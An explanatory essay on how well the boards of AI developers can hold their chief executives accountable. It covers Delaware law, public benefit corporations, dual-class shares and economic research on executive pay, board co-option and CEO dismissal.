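# How effectively boards of AI developers can hold their chief executives accountable

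## What can a board do to a chief executive, and when is the chief executive accountable to it?

A board of directors is the group of people with legal authority over a company. They appoint the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day and in principle answers to them. In practice, chief executives also have influence over boards. They help choose directors, supply much of what directors know about the business, and in some companies hold enough votes to replace the whole board. Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about how well boards cope with this influence. The argument now extends to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), whose chief executives make decisions that can affect a great many people outside the company.

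### The board and its four instruments

Much of the relevant law is Delaware's, because OpenAI and Anthropic, like many other American companies, incorporated there. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs its management, unless the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director with or without a reason, but shareholders cannot simply overrule the board's decisions about a product or a manager.

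Directors have power only as a group. They act by majority vote at a meeting that enough of them attend, so one worried director can only question and argue. They can act without a meeting only if every director consents. The chief executive is often a director too, so if she opposes her dismissal, the others must hold a meeting to remove her.

A board can appoint the chief executive, set her pay, demand information from her and dismiss her. Directors have the most freedom at the appointment, when they can still choose somebody else. Pay works more slowly. Directors can tie a bonus or a grant of shares to the results they care about, and hold back the next grant if they dislike what they see. To get information, they can question the chief executive, call for documents, and hire their own lawyers or engineers to check the answers. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain guide to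 the law, lists hiring and firing executives among the board's ordinary business decisions, alongside long-term strategy. Directors normally need neither a shareholder vote nor a court's permission to dismiss a chief executive.

Even so, the board's power to dismiss a chief executive is limited. Dismissal takes away her office but not her seat as a director, which only shareholders can take away. A company can also give up part of the power by contract. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), a student lender called MPower Financing had agreed not to hire or fire managers without the written consent of two investment funds. MPower's directors could still vote to dismiss a manager, but either fund could block the dismissal.

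### Three tests of accountability

A chief executive may not be accountable even to a board that has these instruments. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about the European Union, observed that people use "accountability" for almost anything good about government, from transparency to efficiency. He defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

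Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences or whether reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who insist on possible sanctions, because without them the actor is only volunteering information. A chief executive whom no board has disciplined can still be accountable on his view, provided that she would have faced consequences for bad conduct. Those consequences need not include losing her job. Bovens also counts a veto, which would include a board's refusal to approve an acquisition or the release of a product. He does not think publishing information to the general public is enough, because no particular body then has to examine it.

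A chief executive is accountable to a board when the board gets the information it needs, judges independently, and can make its sanctions hold. The first condition covers both the duty to explain and the right to question in Bovens's definition. A board that hears only what the chief executive chooses to tell it does not meet it. Bovens does not list independence among his seven elements of accountability, but it has to be added for company boards because a chief executive may have helped to pick the people who judge her. The third condition is also stricter than his definition, because the board must be able to carry a decision through and keep it in force.

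In a hypothetical company that makes medical pumps, the founder is chief executive and sits on the board with four outsiders who have no other dealings with her or the company. In March she tells them that her engineers have fixed a fault that stops the pumps when the battery runs low. The head of quality, who reports to both her and the board, shows the directors April test results in which 6 of 200 pumps still stopped. The directors question the founder, hire an outside engineer who repeats the test and gets the same result, and vote four to one to dismiss her. The bank then tells them that the company's $60 million loan falls due immediately if she stops being chief executive, and the company has $9 million in cash. Eleven days after the vote, the directors reappoint her.

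This board had its information and made its own judgment, but its sanction did not hold, even though nobody disputed that the vote was lawful. The founder suffered bad publicity and spent eleven days out of a job. Bovens's wording accepts informal consequences like these, so one might still call her accountable under it. The stricter test suits boards better, because everyone involved has now learned that the directors cannot make her dismissal last. The next director who hears about a faulty pump will remember that when deciding how hard to press her.

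### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors are fiduciaries, which means they must use their powers for the benefit of others. Delaware law divides this duty into loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company and keeping personal interests out of its decisions. It also requires directors to try to see that senior managers obey the law. From this requirement, courts have developed a duty to monitor a company's most critical risks. Care means making informed decisions. Directors may rely in good faith on officers' reports, but should read them critically.

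Courts enforce all this leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest, acted in good faith and took due care. Directors usually breach the duty of care only through gross negligence, which in company law is close to recklessness, and even then a charter can excuse them from paying damages.

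The rule protects a board that dismisses its chief executive, who will struggle to persuade a court to undo the vote. It also protects a board that considers dismissal and decides against it, because shareholders who think the directors were too lenient face the same presumption. The law therefore leaves directors free to discipline a chief executive but puts rather little pressure on them to do it.

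Much then depends on who the directors are. An independent director does not work for the company and has no disqualifying tie to it, but rulebooks differ on which ties disqualify. For example, a director might be an executive at a supplier with $100 million in revenue, $3 million of which comes from the company. On the thresholds that Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?* lists, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) would rule this director out, because the payments exceed 2% of the supplier's revenue. Nasdaq, the other large American exchange, would not, because its threshold is 5%. Even if a director passes such a test, the NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* also requires the board to find that the director has no material relationship with the company, so directors certify one another as independent.

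That certificate now carries more weight in court. Delaware amended its law in 2025 so that judges presume a listed company's directors to be disinterested if the board has found them independent under exchange rules, and a challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to rebut the presumption. *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened Presumption* (Simmerman, Sorrels and Cramer, 2026) describes the first ruling to apply it, in a dispute over a grant of shares to a company's founder and chairman. The shareholder pointed to board seats and investments that the directors shared with the founder, and to other business ties, but the court did not think them material enough. The amended law also provides that a director's nomination by an interested person is not by itself evidence against that director. A chief executive can therefore propose every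 member of a board that the law regards as independent of her. The second test is whether those directors will judge her independently.

Directors' duties differ with the kind of organisation. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors work for the long-run value of the shareholders' investment. They may look after employees, customers or the public only so far as this serves the shareholders in the end, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

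A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the organisation and its mission. Some nonprofits have voting members, who take the shareholders' place. Where there are none, the directors usually choose their own successors, and no outsider can vote them out. This frees them from investors' control and leaves them answerable mainly to the state's attorney general, who can sue a charity that strays from its purpose.

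Since 2013 Delaware has offered a form in between, the public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. The affected people cannot enforce this balancing, because the directors owe them no duty. Only shareholders can sue over it, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, that is a $10 billion stake. Once a company lists its shares, $2 million worth is enough. The company must also report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

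The law also gives PBC directors a safe harbour, treating them as having done their duty if a decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". No court had directly interpreted these duties until July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026). The first case involved MPower, where a committee of directors had approved an emergency loan that could raise the two funds' holding from about 25% of the shares to nearly 85%. Owners of more than half the shares had objected and asked for a vote, but the company did not hold one.

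Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because it would conflict with their duty to balance three interests, and he dismissed the suit. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was independent. They complained that it had not searched hard enough for a better deal, but that concerned only one of the three interests.

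That case bears on the question only indirectly, because nobody in it was trying to discipline a chief executive. By the same reasoning, if a PBC board dismissed a profitable chief executive for endangering the company's public purpose, a shareholder lawsuit against the directors would probably fail, provided that they were informed and had no stake in the outcome. A lawsuit would probably also fail if the board considered the same danger and kept her.

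### Shares with extra votes

All of this assumes that the directors stay in office long enough to act, which depends on who holds the votes. A charter can create classes of shares with different numbers of votes per share. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only a little over one eleventh of the shares for a majority. With 10 shares out of 100, she casts 100 votes against 90. Meta has shares of both kinds. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, held 13.6% of the equity and a majority of the votes, according to *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024).

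If the founder of the medical pump maker had held such shares, she could have returned without a bank's help by voting out the four directors and letting their replacements reappoint her. But a charter can also reserve the election of certain directors to one class of shares, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Whoever holds that class can protect a board from a chief executive or from investors.

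Stock exchanges call a listed company "controlled" when one person, group or company holds more than 50% of the votes for directors (NYSE, *Listed Company Manual*, 2026). A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, or the independent committees that nominate directors and set executives' pay at other listed companies. Under Delaware law, someone with a third of the votes and authority over the business can count as a controlling stockholder for some purposes, if the two together give them the practical power of a majority stockholder.

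### Harm to people who hold no shares

A shareholder of Meta asked the court to widen what directors must consider. He argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so they lose when one company profits at the expense of the wider economy. Laster dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. He noted that the underlying problem was externalities, costs that fall on people other than those who cause them, as when a factory profits from a cheap, dirty process and its neighbours bear most of the pollution. The complaint alleged that Meta's own researchers had linked Instagram to worse body image in one in three teenage girls, and that the company held back from acting because young users mattered to its revenue. Laster had to take these allegations as true at that stage.

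Chief executives of AI developers face such choices when they decide how long to test a model, when to release it and with what safeguards. If a model then helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer first, and most of them own no shares in the developer and cannot vote for its directors. The directors of an ordinary corporation may consider that harm only as a risk to the company. PBC directors must also weigh the harm to the hospital and its patients, but the patients cannot enforce that duty. The boards of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI offer the most evidence of how this works in practice. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

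## Why might a board fail to control the chief executive it hired?

The directors of the medical pump company formed their own judgment of their founder but could not keep her out. Economists who study boards mostly worry about directors who can discipline a chief executive but do not want to. They have tested this mainly by studying pay, because listed companies publish it and because a chief executive's interest in it clearly conflicts with the shareholders'. Directors who are unwilling to refuse a chief executive a bonus may also hesitate to dismiss her.

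Economists and lawyers hold two main views. According to managerial power theory, executives influence the boards that set their pay, and so get better terms than they would by bargaining at arm's length. According to the optimal contracting view, pay and board structure mostly reflect shareholders' interests, given what good managers can earn elsewhere and what it costs to monitor them.

### Why directors go along

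An agency problem arises when someone who acts on behalf of others can serve herself at their expense. Economists had usually treated the chief executive as the agent and the board as part of the remedy. In *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem*, Bebchuk and Fried (2003) argue that directors are agents too. They also spend other people's money, and they have their own reasons for keeping the chief executive happy. This theory of managerial power concerns listed companies that have no controlling shareholder.

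Directors generally want to keep their seats, which bring money, prestige and useful contacts. At the 200 largest American companies, directors earned an average of $152,626 in 2001, and at Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt that year, each director earned $380,000. Shareholders usually vote on a single list of candidates that management has proposed, because dissidents face serious obstacles to proposing their own. A director therefore needs to stay on management's list to stay on the board, and the chief executive has considerable influence over that list. She can also affect what directors earn. A director known for haggling over executives' pay can expect fewer invitations to join other companies' boards.

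A director gains little by resisting the chief executive, because most directors own only a tiny part of the company. A director who holds 0.01% of the shares and persuades the chief executive to accept $10 million less gains $1,000, but risks losing a seat worth perhaps $150,000 a year.

Even a director who wants to resist the chief executive may not know enough to do it. Directors have limited time, and they rely on figures from the company's personnel staff, who work for the chief executive, and from pay consultants, whom those staff usually hire. The consultants' firm may also have bigger contracts with the company that it does not want to lose. Consultants typically compare the chief executive's pay with pay at a peer group of companies. Bebchuk and Fried cite a review of 100 large companies in which 96 used peer groups, and a large majority of those 96 set pay at or above the group's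 median. If most companies insist on paying at least the median, the median goes up every year.

A takeover could in principle remove a chief executive when the board will not, but most companies had staggered boards. Only some seats on a staggered board come up for election each year, so a hostile buyer had to win two annual elections to gain control. Hostile buyers in the late 1990s also paid an average of 40% above the market price, so a chief executive could waste a lot of shareholders' money before a takeover to replace her became worthwhile.

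### Outrage and disguise

On this theory, the main limit on pay is what Bebchuk and Fried call outrage. Directors and executives dislike public embarrassment, and shareholders who are angry enough may support a rival list of directors or a takeover. One study they cite found that chief executives whose pay was criticised in shareholder resolutions in the 1990s earned on average $2.7 million a year less over the next two years. That drop is hard to explain if companies had been paying them only what was needed to keep them.

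Outsiders can only be outraged by pay they notice, so executives have a reason to prefer pay that is hard to see. WorldCom, a telephone company that later collapsed in an accounting scandal, lent its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, more than $400 million at 2.15% interest when he would have paid over 5% elsewhere. The lower rate saved him more than $11 million a year, but WorldCom left this benefit out of the executive pay tables that investors and journalists read. Congress banned such loans in 2002. Pensions and consulting contracts for retired executives were also hard to see, because companies did not have to put a dollar value on them.

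Farewell payments affect a board's power to dismiss more directly. When Jill Barad resigned under pressure as chief executive of the toymaker Mattel, her contract entitled her to $26.4 million and a pension of more than $700,000 a year. The board also forgave a $4.2 million loan and gave her another $3.3 million in cash, though it owed her neither. Bebchuk and Fried suggest that some directors will not vote to remove a chief executive without a generous payment, and that others pay to make an unpleasant task easier. They accept that shareholders may still gain if the payment secures the votes to remove someone who is doing worse damage. In their book *Pay Without Performance* (2004), they were more concerned with incentives than with the sums themselves, and argued that the pay schemes such boards agree to can reward executives for actions that reduce a company's long-term value.

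Most of the statistics behind the theory are correlations, and some have innocent explanations. One that is harder to explain away comes from a study of 129 companies that adopted takeover defences between 1979 and 1987. Their chief executives already earned more than the market rate, and the excess grew after the companies adopted the defences. Takeover defences make a chief executive's job safer, and a safer job should need less pay to attract someone, so a board bargaining at arm's length would have paid less.

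### Pay for luck

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, looked for a sharper test. They began from a standard result in the theory of contracts. A company's performance depends partly on what the chief executive does, partly on events that everyone can observe and she cannot affect, and partly on noise. Shareholders should strip out the observable events before rewarding her:

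pay = fixed sum + share × (performance − effect of observable luck)

If an oil company's profits rise by $100 million and $60 million of that comes from a higher oil price, the chief executive should get a share of only the other $40 million. Paying her for the $60 million gives her no reason to work harder. It also makes her income riskier, so she will want more money to compensate.

The first test used 827 yearly observations of the largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. The price of oil collapsed at the end of 1985 because Saudi Arabia decided to pump more, and American chief executives had no part in that decision. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated how much of each company's performance was due to the oil price, then measured how pay responded to that part alone. Pay would not have responded if boards had excluded luck when setting it.

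Chief executives' pay responded to luck about as strongly as it did to performance in general. When shareholders' wealth rose by 1%, pay rose by about 0.38% overall and by 0.35% if the gain came from the oil price. When performance was measured by accounting profits, pay rose by 0.8% for each percentage point of return in general and by 2.15% for each point that came from oil, but the second estimate is too rough to show that luck raised pay more than skill did.

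They found the same pattern in 792 large companies from 1984 to 1991, measuring luck first by changes in exchange rates that affected each industry's foreign competitors, and then by the average performance of the rest of the industry. An extra $1,000 of profit added 17 cents to the chief executive's salary and bonus on average, while an extra $1,000 that came from exchange rates added 35 cents, again with a wide margin of error. Boards set salary and bonus afresh each year, so directors could have filtered out the luck but did not.

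A board might have defensible reasons to pay its chief executive for luck. When oil prices are high, other companies may offer more for people who can run an oil company. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence of this. Chief executives did not change more often in good times, and on accounting measures the industries with the most turnover had the least pay for luck. A board may also want to reward a chief executive who foresaw the boom, but the study measured what happened to the average chief executive, including those who did not foresee it. Directors may also find it hard to tell luck from skill.

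Comparing companies with different kinds of board helps to choose among these explanations. Each additional large shareholder on the board (someone other than the chief executive who owns more than 5% of the shares) was associated with 23% to 33% less pay for luck, while pay for performance in general hardly changed. If high oil prices made oil executives more valuable, companies with a large shareholder on the board would have to pay for that too. And if directors could not recognise luck, it is odd that directors with their own money at stake did so better. This was not an experiment, and companies with large shareholders on the board may differ in other ways. The comparison is still better evidence than a high salary, because it shows that pay departed from what the contract theory recommends, and did so more where nobody on the board had much to lose.

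An earlier version of the study, by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2000), allowed for both views. It concluded that optimal contracting better described well-governed companies, while badly governed ones looked more as if the chief executive had taken over setting her own pay.

### What the market would pay anyway

Defenders of the optimal contracting view have a simpler explanation for high pay, which is that companies have grown. Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), modelled a market in which companies compete for managers of slightly different ability. A manager who raises a company's value by 0.1% is worth $1 million to a company with a value of $1 billion and $100 million to one with a value of $100 billion. The largest company will therefore outbid the others for the best manager, the second largest will get the second best, and so on down the list. At each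 step the extra pay for a slightly better manager equals the extra value that she would add. Adding up these steps gives the pay of every chief executive:

w = D × R^(β/α) × S^(γ − β/α)

Here w is the chief executive's pay, S is the value of her company, and R is the value of a reference company, the 250th largest in the country. D is a constant that depends on how much talent affects a company's value and how scarce talent is near the reference company's rank. The other letters describe the market. α measures how quickly companies get smaller as one goes down the ranking, and at α = 1 the second largest is half the size of the largest. β measures how evenly ability is spread among the best managers. γ measures how a manager's effect grows with the size of the company, and at γ = 1 she adds the same percentage to a large company as to a small one. Gabaix and Landier concluded that α and γ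 are both close to 1 and β is close to 2/3, which reduces the formula to

w = D × R^(2/3) × S^(1/3)

Suppose the reference company is worth $10 billion and pays its chief executive $5 million. A company worth $80 billion is eight times as large, and pay rises with the cube root of size, so its chief executive earns twice as much, $10 million. If every company in the country then becomes eight times as valuable, pay at both rises eightfold, to $40 million and $80 million. If the reference company instead stayed at $10 billion while the others grew, it would fall in the ranking but would still have to raise pay to $20 million, because larger companies would be bidding for anyone it might want to hire.

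A chief executive's pay can quadruple without any change in her board, her ability or her company. Between 1980 and 2003, the pay of American chief executives and the market value of large companies both rose about sixfold. Gabaix and Landier attributed the whole increase in pay to the increase in company size. They also found that chief executives differed very little in ability. Replacing the 250th-ranked chief executive with the best one would raise the company's value by only 0.016%, though the best one earns over 500% more.

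The formula fits the data well. Among the 1,000 largest American companies between 1992 and 2004, pay rose with the company's own size to the power 0.37 and with the reference company's size to the power 0.72, close to the predicted one third and two thirds. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, later checked the formula against the financial crisis. Between 2007 and 2009, average company value fell by 17% and pay by 28%. Over the next two years, value rose by 19% and pay by 22%. Pay moved in the predicted direction both times, although it fell by rather more than the model implies.

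The market account explains earlier decades less well. Marginal Revolution's *Update on CEO pay* (2007), a post on an economics blog, suggested that before 1970 social convention had held pay far below what chief executives were worth to their companies. The market account would then describe what happens once that convention has gone. This social restraint on pay is also close to what Bebchuk and Fried mean by outrage.

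Gabaix and Landier also doubted that managerial power could explain the whole rise in chief executives' pay since 1980. If it did, the average chief executive would be taking about 80% of her pay from shareholders without earning it, which they thought implausible. They thought managerial power probably did explain some of the most extreme packages. In their data, weaker shareholder rights went with higher pay, but a typical difference in those rights (one standard deviation) went with a difference in pay of only about 6%.

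Gabaix and Landier's model, however, does not include boards. It assumes that companies choose managers as their owners would, so it can explain how much chief executives earn without showing that boards can refuse them anything. Gabaix and Landier also recognised that if a few badly governed companies overpay, the rest have to move closer to their offers or lose the people they want. Even a perfectly independent board that pays the market rate may therefore be paying more because other boards are weak.

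Kevin Murphy, an economist who specialises in executive pay, raised a different objection. Companies often pay chief executives hired from outside more than those promoted from within, even though outsiders have had no chance to win over the directors. If pay came from power over the board, one would expect insiders to be paid more.

Bebchuk and Fried argued that even a board's pay negotiations with a prospective chief executive are not at arm's length. The directors know that the candidate, once in office, will influence their renomination and fees, and they want to get on with her. Paying her a few million dollars more costs them almost nothing personally, but if the talks break down, they face embarrassment and another search. The staff and consultants who prepare the figures also want to please their next boss.

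This explains why an outsider might get more than a board that bargained hard would give her. It explains less well why she gets more than an insider, who will have the same influence over the directors once appointed. The market explanation fits better here, because an outsider usually has a good job already and the company has to pay her enough to leave it. Murphy has the stronger argument on this point, but he has shown only that power over the board is not the sole source of high pay. Bebchuk and Fried had already said that they did not mean their theory to replace optimal contracting completely.

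Murphy also doubted that managerial power could explain the 1990s, when pay rose sharply although chief executives seemed to be losing power. Bebchuk and Fried replied that takeover defences had grown stronger in those years. Investors had also demanded more pay in stock options, which let the holder buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, and executives took advantage of this demand to get options on top of their salaries. Ordinary options pay out whenever the whole market rises, and in 2001 only about 5% of the 250 largest companies used options that excluded any of that gain. Shareholders are also less easily outraged by executive pay when they are making a lot of money themselves.

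### How success buys a friendlier board

Both sides of the argument about pay largely take the board as given. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked what determines how independent a board is. In their model, the chief executive and the existing directors negotiate, sometimes tacitly, over who will fill each vacancy. Her bargaining strength depends on how able she seems compared with her possible replacements. The directors revise their estimate of her ability as results come in, as Hermalin and Weisbach explained in a working-paper version.

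This simplified example of the bargaining uses invented numbers. A company hires a chief executive whom the directors expect to add $100 million a year to profits, the same amount they would expect from any other good candidate. In her first year she seems to add $220 million. The directors suspect some of this was luck, so they raise their estimate only halfway, to $160 million. If she left and another good candidate replaced her, they would expect profits to be $60 million a year lower.

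One of the directors then retires. The others want to appoint a stranger who will watch the chief executive closely, and they think this scrutiny would save $20 million a year by stopping bad projects. She wants a former colleague, who would make her job safer, and she would leave rather than accept the stranger. The directors appoint the colleague, because insisting on the stranger would mean risking $60 million to gain $20 million.

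If the first-year result had been $120 million, the estimate would have been $110 million. Her departure would have cost only $10 million, so the directors would have appointed the stranger and let her decide whether to stay. If the result had been $60 million, the estimate would have fallen to $80 million and the directors would have replaced her.

A board may become less able to control its chief executive even if its directors are diligent, don't fear for their seats, and serve the shareholders well on the figures they have. After several good years and several retirements from the board, she may face directors who are largely people she wanted there. They would have to notice and act if her results got worse or she started to take dangerous risks. Some of her success may have been luck, which the earlier directors could only partly allow for, so she can gain a friendlier board, as well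 as a bigger bonus, partly through luck.

The bargain makes sense only for those whose money is counted. The $20 million in the example is what oversight is worth to the company, and it leaves out any protection that closer scrutiny would give people outside. From the public's point of view, the directors of an ordinary corporation may therefore give up their independence for too little in return.

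Comparing the profits of companies with different boards is a poor way to measure the effect of board independence, because good results can produce a board friendly to the chief executive. Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, surveyed the research and reported that a board's make-up is related to particular decisions, including whether to replace the chief executive and how much to pay her, but not to company performance.

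### What a chief executive tells a strict board

A board may be friendly because the chief executive made it so, or because directors gave way to her. But Adams and Ferreira (2007) argued in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* that shareholders may sometimes be better off with a friendly board. Directors both advise and monitor the chief executive, and they need information to do either. If she tells them more, she gets better advice but closer monitoring. An independent board monitors her more strictly, so she may prefer to tell it less.

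Suppose a chief executive learns of a possible fault in a new product. The directors' advice on how to fix it would be worth $3 million to her through her shares, but she would lose $10 million if they overruled her and delayed the launch. A strict board that heard about the fault would overrule her half the time. Telling it would cost her $5 million on average, which is more than the advice is worth, so she keeps quiet. A friendlier board would overrule her one time in five, at an average cost of $2 million, so she tells it. The friendlier board therefore overrules her more often than the strict board, which never hears of the fault.

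Adams and Ferreira have not given an argument for filling a board with the chief executive's friends, because a board that would never overrule her learns just as much and does nothing with it. Their result also depends on her controlling what the board learns. A board with its own sources loses less information by being strict. At the pump company, the head of quality reported to the board as well as to the founder, and the directors heard about the failed tests anyway. Adams and Ferreira also compared single boards with systems of two boards, where one body need not both advise and monitor the chief executive. Their model shows that a friendly board can be best, but not how often it is.

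### What each theory predicts

The theories make different predictions about who joins a board, what the chief executive earns and when she loses her job. The models do not cover every case, so some entries below are inferences from their logic.

| Theory | Appointments to the board | Pay | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial power (Bebchuk and Fried) | People who will go along with the chief executive, even if her record is mediocre | Higher, less tied to performance and better disguised where the board is weak; lower after public anger | Late, and often with payments that the company does not owe |
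| Optimal contracting, with the pay model of Gabaix and Landier | Whoever serves the shareholders best | Rises and falls with the size of companies across the whole market | When a successor would be worth more, after the cost of the change; the pay model itself does not cover dismissal |
| Bargaining (Hermalin and Weisbach) | Friendlier directors after good results, more independent ones after poor results | Rises with her apparent ability, including some luck | Likely after early failure, less likely once success has won her a friendlier board |
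| Friendly boards (Adams and Ferreira) | Less independent directors where the board relies on her for information and advice | No distinct prediction | Less ready for any given piece of bad news, but with more news to act on |

Pay is the weakest evidence for choosing between explanations of why boards fail to control chief executives, because a large pay package can result from a large company, an able manager or timid directors. Pay also gives a board little influence over a chief executive who is already very rich, as several heads of AI developers are.

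Appointments and dismissals are better evidence for distinguishing the theories. If chief executives with poor records still fill their boards with allies, managerial power theory can explain it more easily than Hermalin and Weisbach's theory, under which a poor record should leave a chief executive with nothing to bargain with. After a run of bad results, a board that deferred to a chief executive because it thought her able should revise its opinion and replace her, while a captured board should find reasons to wait. Researchers have looked for this difference in companies where many directors joined after the chief executive.

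## Does a chief executive's influence over appointments weaken oversight?

In the 1990s many American chief executives openly helped choose the directors who would oversee them. Some sat on the nominating committee, the group of directors that proposes candidates for the board. Some companies had no nominating committee, which presumably gave the chief executive even more say.

Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied 766 outside directors who joined Fortune 500 companies in the mid-1990s. When the chief executive was involved in selecting directors, companies appointed fewer independent directors and more "grey" ones, meaning outsiders with a conflict of interest. Share prices also reacted less well to new independent directors if the chief executive had helped to choose them. A working-paper version found that these directors more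 often sat on many other boards, so they probably had less time for the new one. However, companies that let the chief executive pick directors may already have had weak boards, and the study didn't examine what directors did after they joined.

Chief executives' formal involvement in nominating directors has almost disappeared. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the NYSE and Nasdaq adopted rules that required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and to let only independent directors handle nominations. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) reports that the chief executive was formally involved in nominations at about 54% of large companies in 1998 and at 1.9% in 2010.

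Companies have to disclose who recommended each new independent director. *Searching for Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2025) used these disclosures from 2010 to 2019 and found that search firms had recommended 42% of the new directors, sitting independent directors 29%, and the chief executive or other executives 20%. The 20% figure is probably a minimum for the chief executive's influence, because she can also suggest a name to a search firm or a friendly director, and she normally at least approves the final list.

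A chief executive may also influence what directors do once they have joined. Kim (2009), in *Three Essays on Corporate Boards*, examined committees at the 100 largest American companies between 1996 and 2006. Where the chief executive had a direct hand in assigning committee seats, directors with financial or family ties to her or the company sat on 30% of the board's committees on average, against 19% elsewhere. They held 21% of the seats on the audit committee, which checks the accounts, against 8% elsewhere. The chief executive might know best which of these directors give good advice, but that is a poor reason to have them check her figures. When new rules stopped chief executives from assigning seats, tied directors also lost places on finance and executive committees, where the rules still allowed them, which suggests that the companies had not needed their advice there.

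### Directors who joined after the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen wanted a measure of the chief executive's influence that would still work after she had left the nominating committee. They counted the directors who had joined since she took office:

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive ÷ all directors

If six of a company's nine directors joined after the chief executive, co-option is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. A second version of the measure gives more weight to directors who have served longer. If those six have served three years each and the other three have served twelve years each, the six account for 18 of the board's 54 years of service, and weighted co-option is 0.33.

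The co-option measure is crude because it treats a stranger found by a search firm the same as the chief executive's old colleague. Ferri and colleagues' figures suggest that management would have formally recommended only about one of six new independent directors. But the measure does capture a change that the share of independent directors misses. In a sample of about 1,500 listed American companies between 1996 and 2010, roughly 69% of directors were independent regardless of how long the chief executive had served. Co-option, however, rose steadily during her time in office, because new independent directors replaced those who had been there before her.

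Coles and colleagues then tested turnover-performance sensitivity, which is how much more likely a chief executive is to lose her job when the company does badly. They measured performance as the past year's return to shareholders minus the return on the market as a whole. In their main estimate, the effect of performance on dismissal depends on co-option:

effect of return on the log-odds of dismissal = −2.15 + 2.02 × co-option

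Poor returns make dismissal more likely, but this effect shrinks towards zero as more directors are co-opted. If a company's shares trail the market by 30 percentage points, the odds of dismissal (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) rise by about 67% where two of nine directors are co-opted, about 27% where six are, and only 4% where all nine are.

The average chief executive in the sample had a 2.5% chance of being dismissed in any year. A terrible year would raise that to about 3.2% on the more co-opted board and 4.1% on the less co-opted one, so even that board would keep its chief executive about 96 times out of 100.

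The share of independent directors made no clear difference to dismissals. Boards were less likely to dismiss a chief executive over bad results when more of their independent directors had joined after her, and more likely when more had joined before her. A chief executive also earned about 7% more, or $345,000 a year, when the share of all directors who had joined after her was one standard deviation higher (about three seats on a board of nine). Her pay was no more closely tied to performance, so the extra money did not compensate her for riskier pay.

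Hasan and Miah (2024) describe in *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* how these results made co-option a popular measure among researchers. Others have since linked co-option to further signs of lax oversight. In *Co-opted Boards and Corporate Cash Holdings*, Ghafoor, Yousaf and Li (2024) found that companies with more co-opted boards hold more cash, which they interpret as managers serving themselves. Clawback provisions let a company recover pay from its executives. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* found that co-opted boards were less likely to adopt these provisions, especially where they were more likely to be used.

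### Capture or a good record?

One weakness of the dismissal result is its imprecise measure of dismissal. Companies often announce a dismissal as a resignation, so Coles and colleagues counted every departure before age 60 as forced. This measure wrongly includes a chief executive who leaves at 45 to start a company and misses one whose board pushes her out at 61.

Their main regression also found, awkwardly, that at a given level of performance, chief executives with more co-opted boards were more likely to leave before 60. This may be partly mechanical, because co-option builds up during a chief executive's time in office and so tends to be highest in any one company shortly before she leaves. The regression still shows that dismissals follow share returns less closely on co-opted boards, but it doesn't show that these boards seldom dismiss anyone.

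Hermalin and Weisbach's account also suggests that a co-opted board might react less to a bad year for a reason other than weak oversight. Most co-opted boards work with chief executives who have held the job for a long time, usually because they did well. Directors who have watched a chief executive succeed for ten years should give less weight to one bad year than directors who have watched theirs for only two.

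Coles and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by removing the part of co-option that length of service could explain. The effect on dismissals remained in their main tests. When they also allowed other features of the board and company to affect how dismissals responded to performance, the effect remained for the co-option measure weighted by directors' service, but for the unweighted measure it was similar in size and no longer statistically significant. Capture probably explains some of the pattern, but these data aren't enough to determine how much.

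### Friends who pass the independence test

A director can have no business ties to the company and still find it hard to judge its chief executive. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, looked for social ties at the 100 largest American companies between 1996 and 2005. They treated a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two shared at least two of six things: military service, a university at around the same time, a home region, an academic subject, an industry, or a connection through another director. Under the usual definition, 87% of boards had an independent majority, but only 62% did when socially tied directors were not counted as independent.

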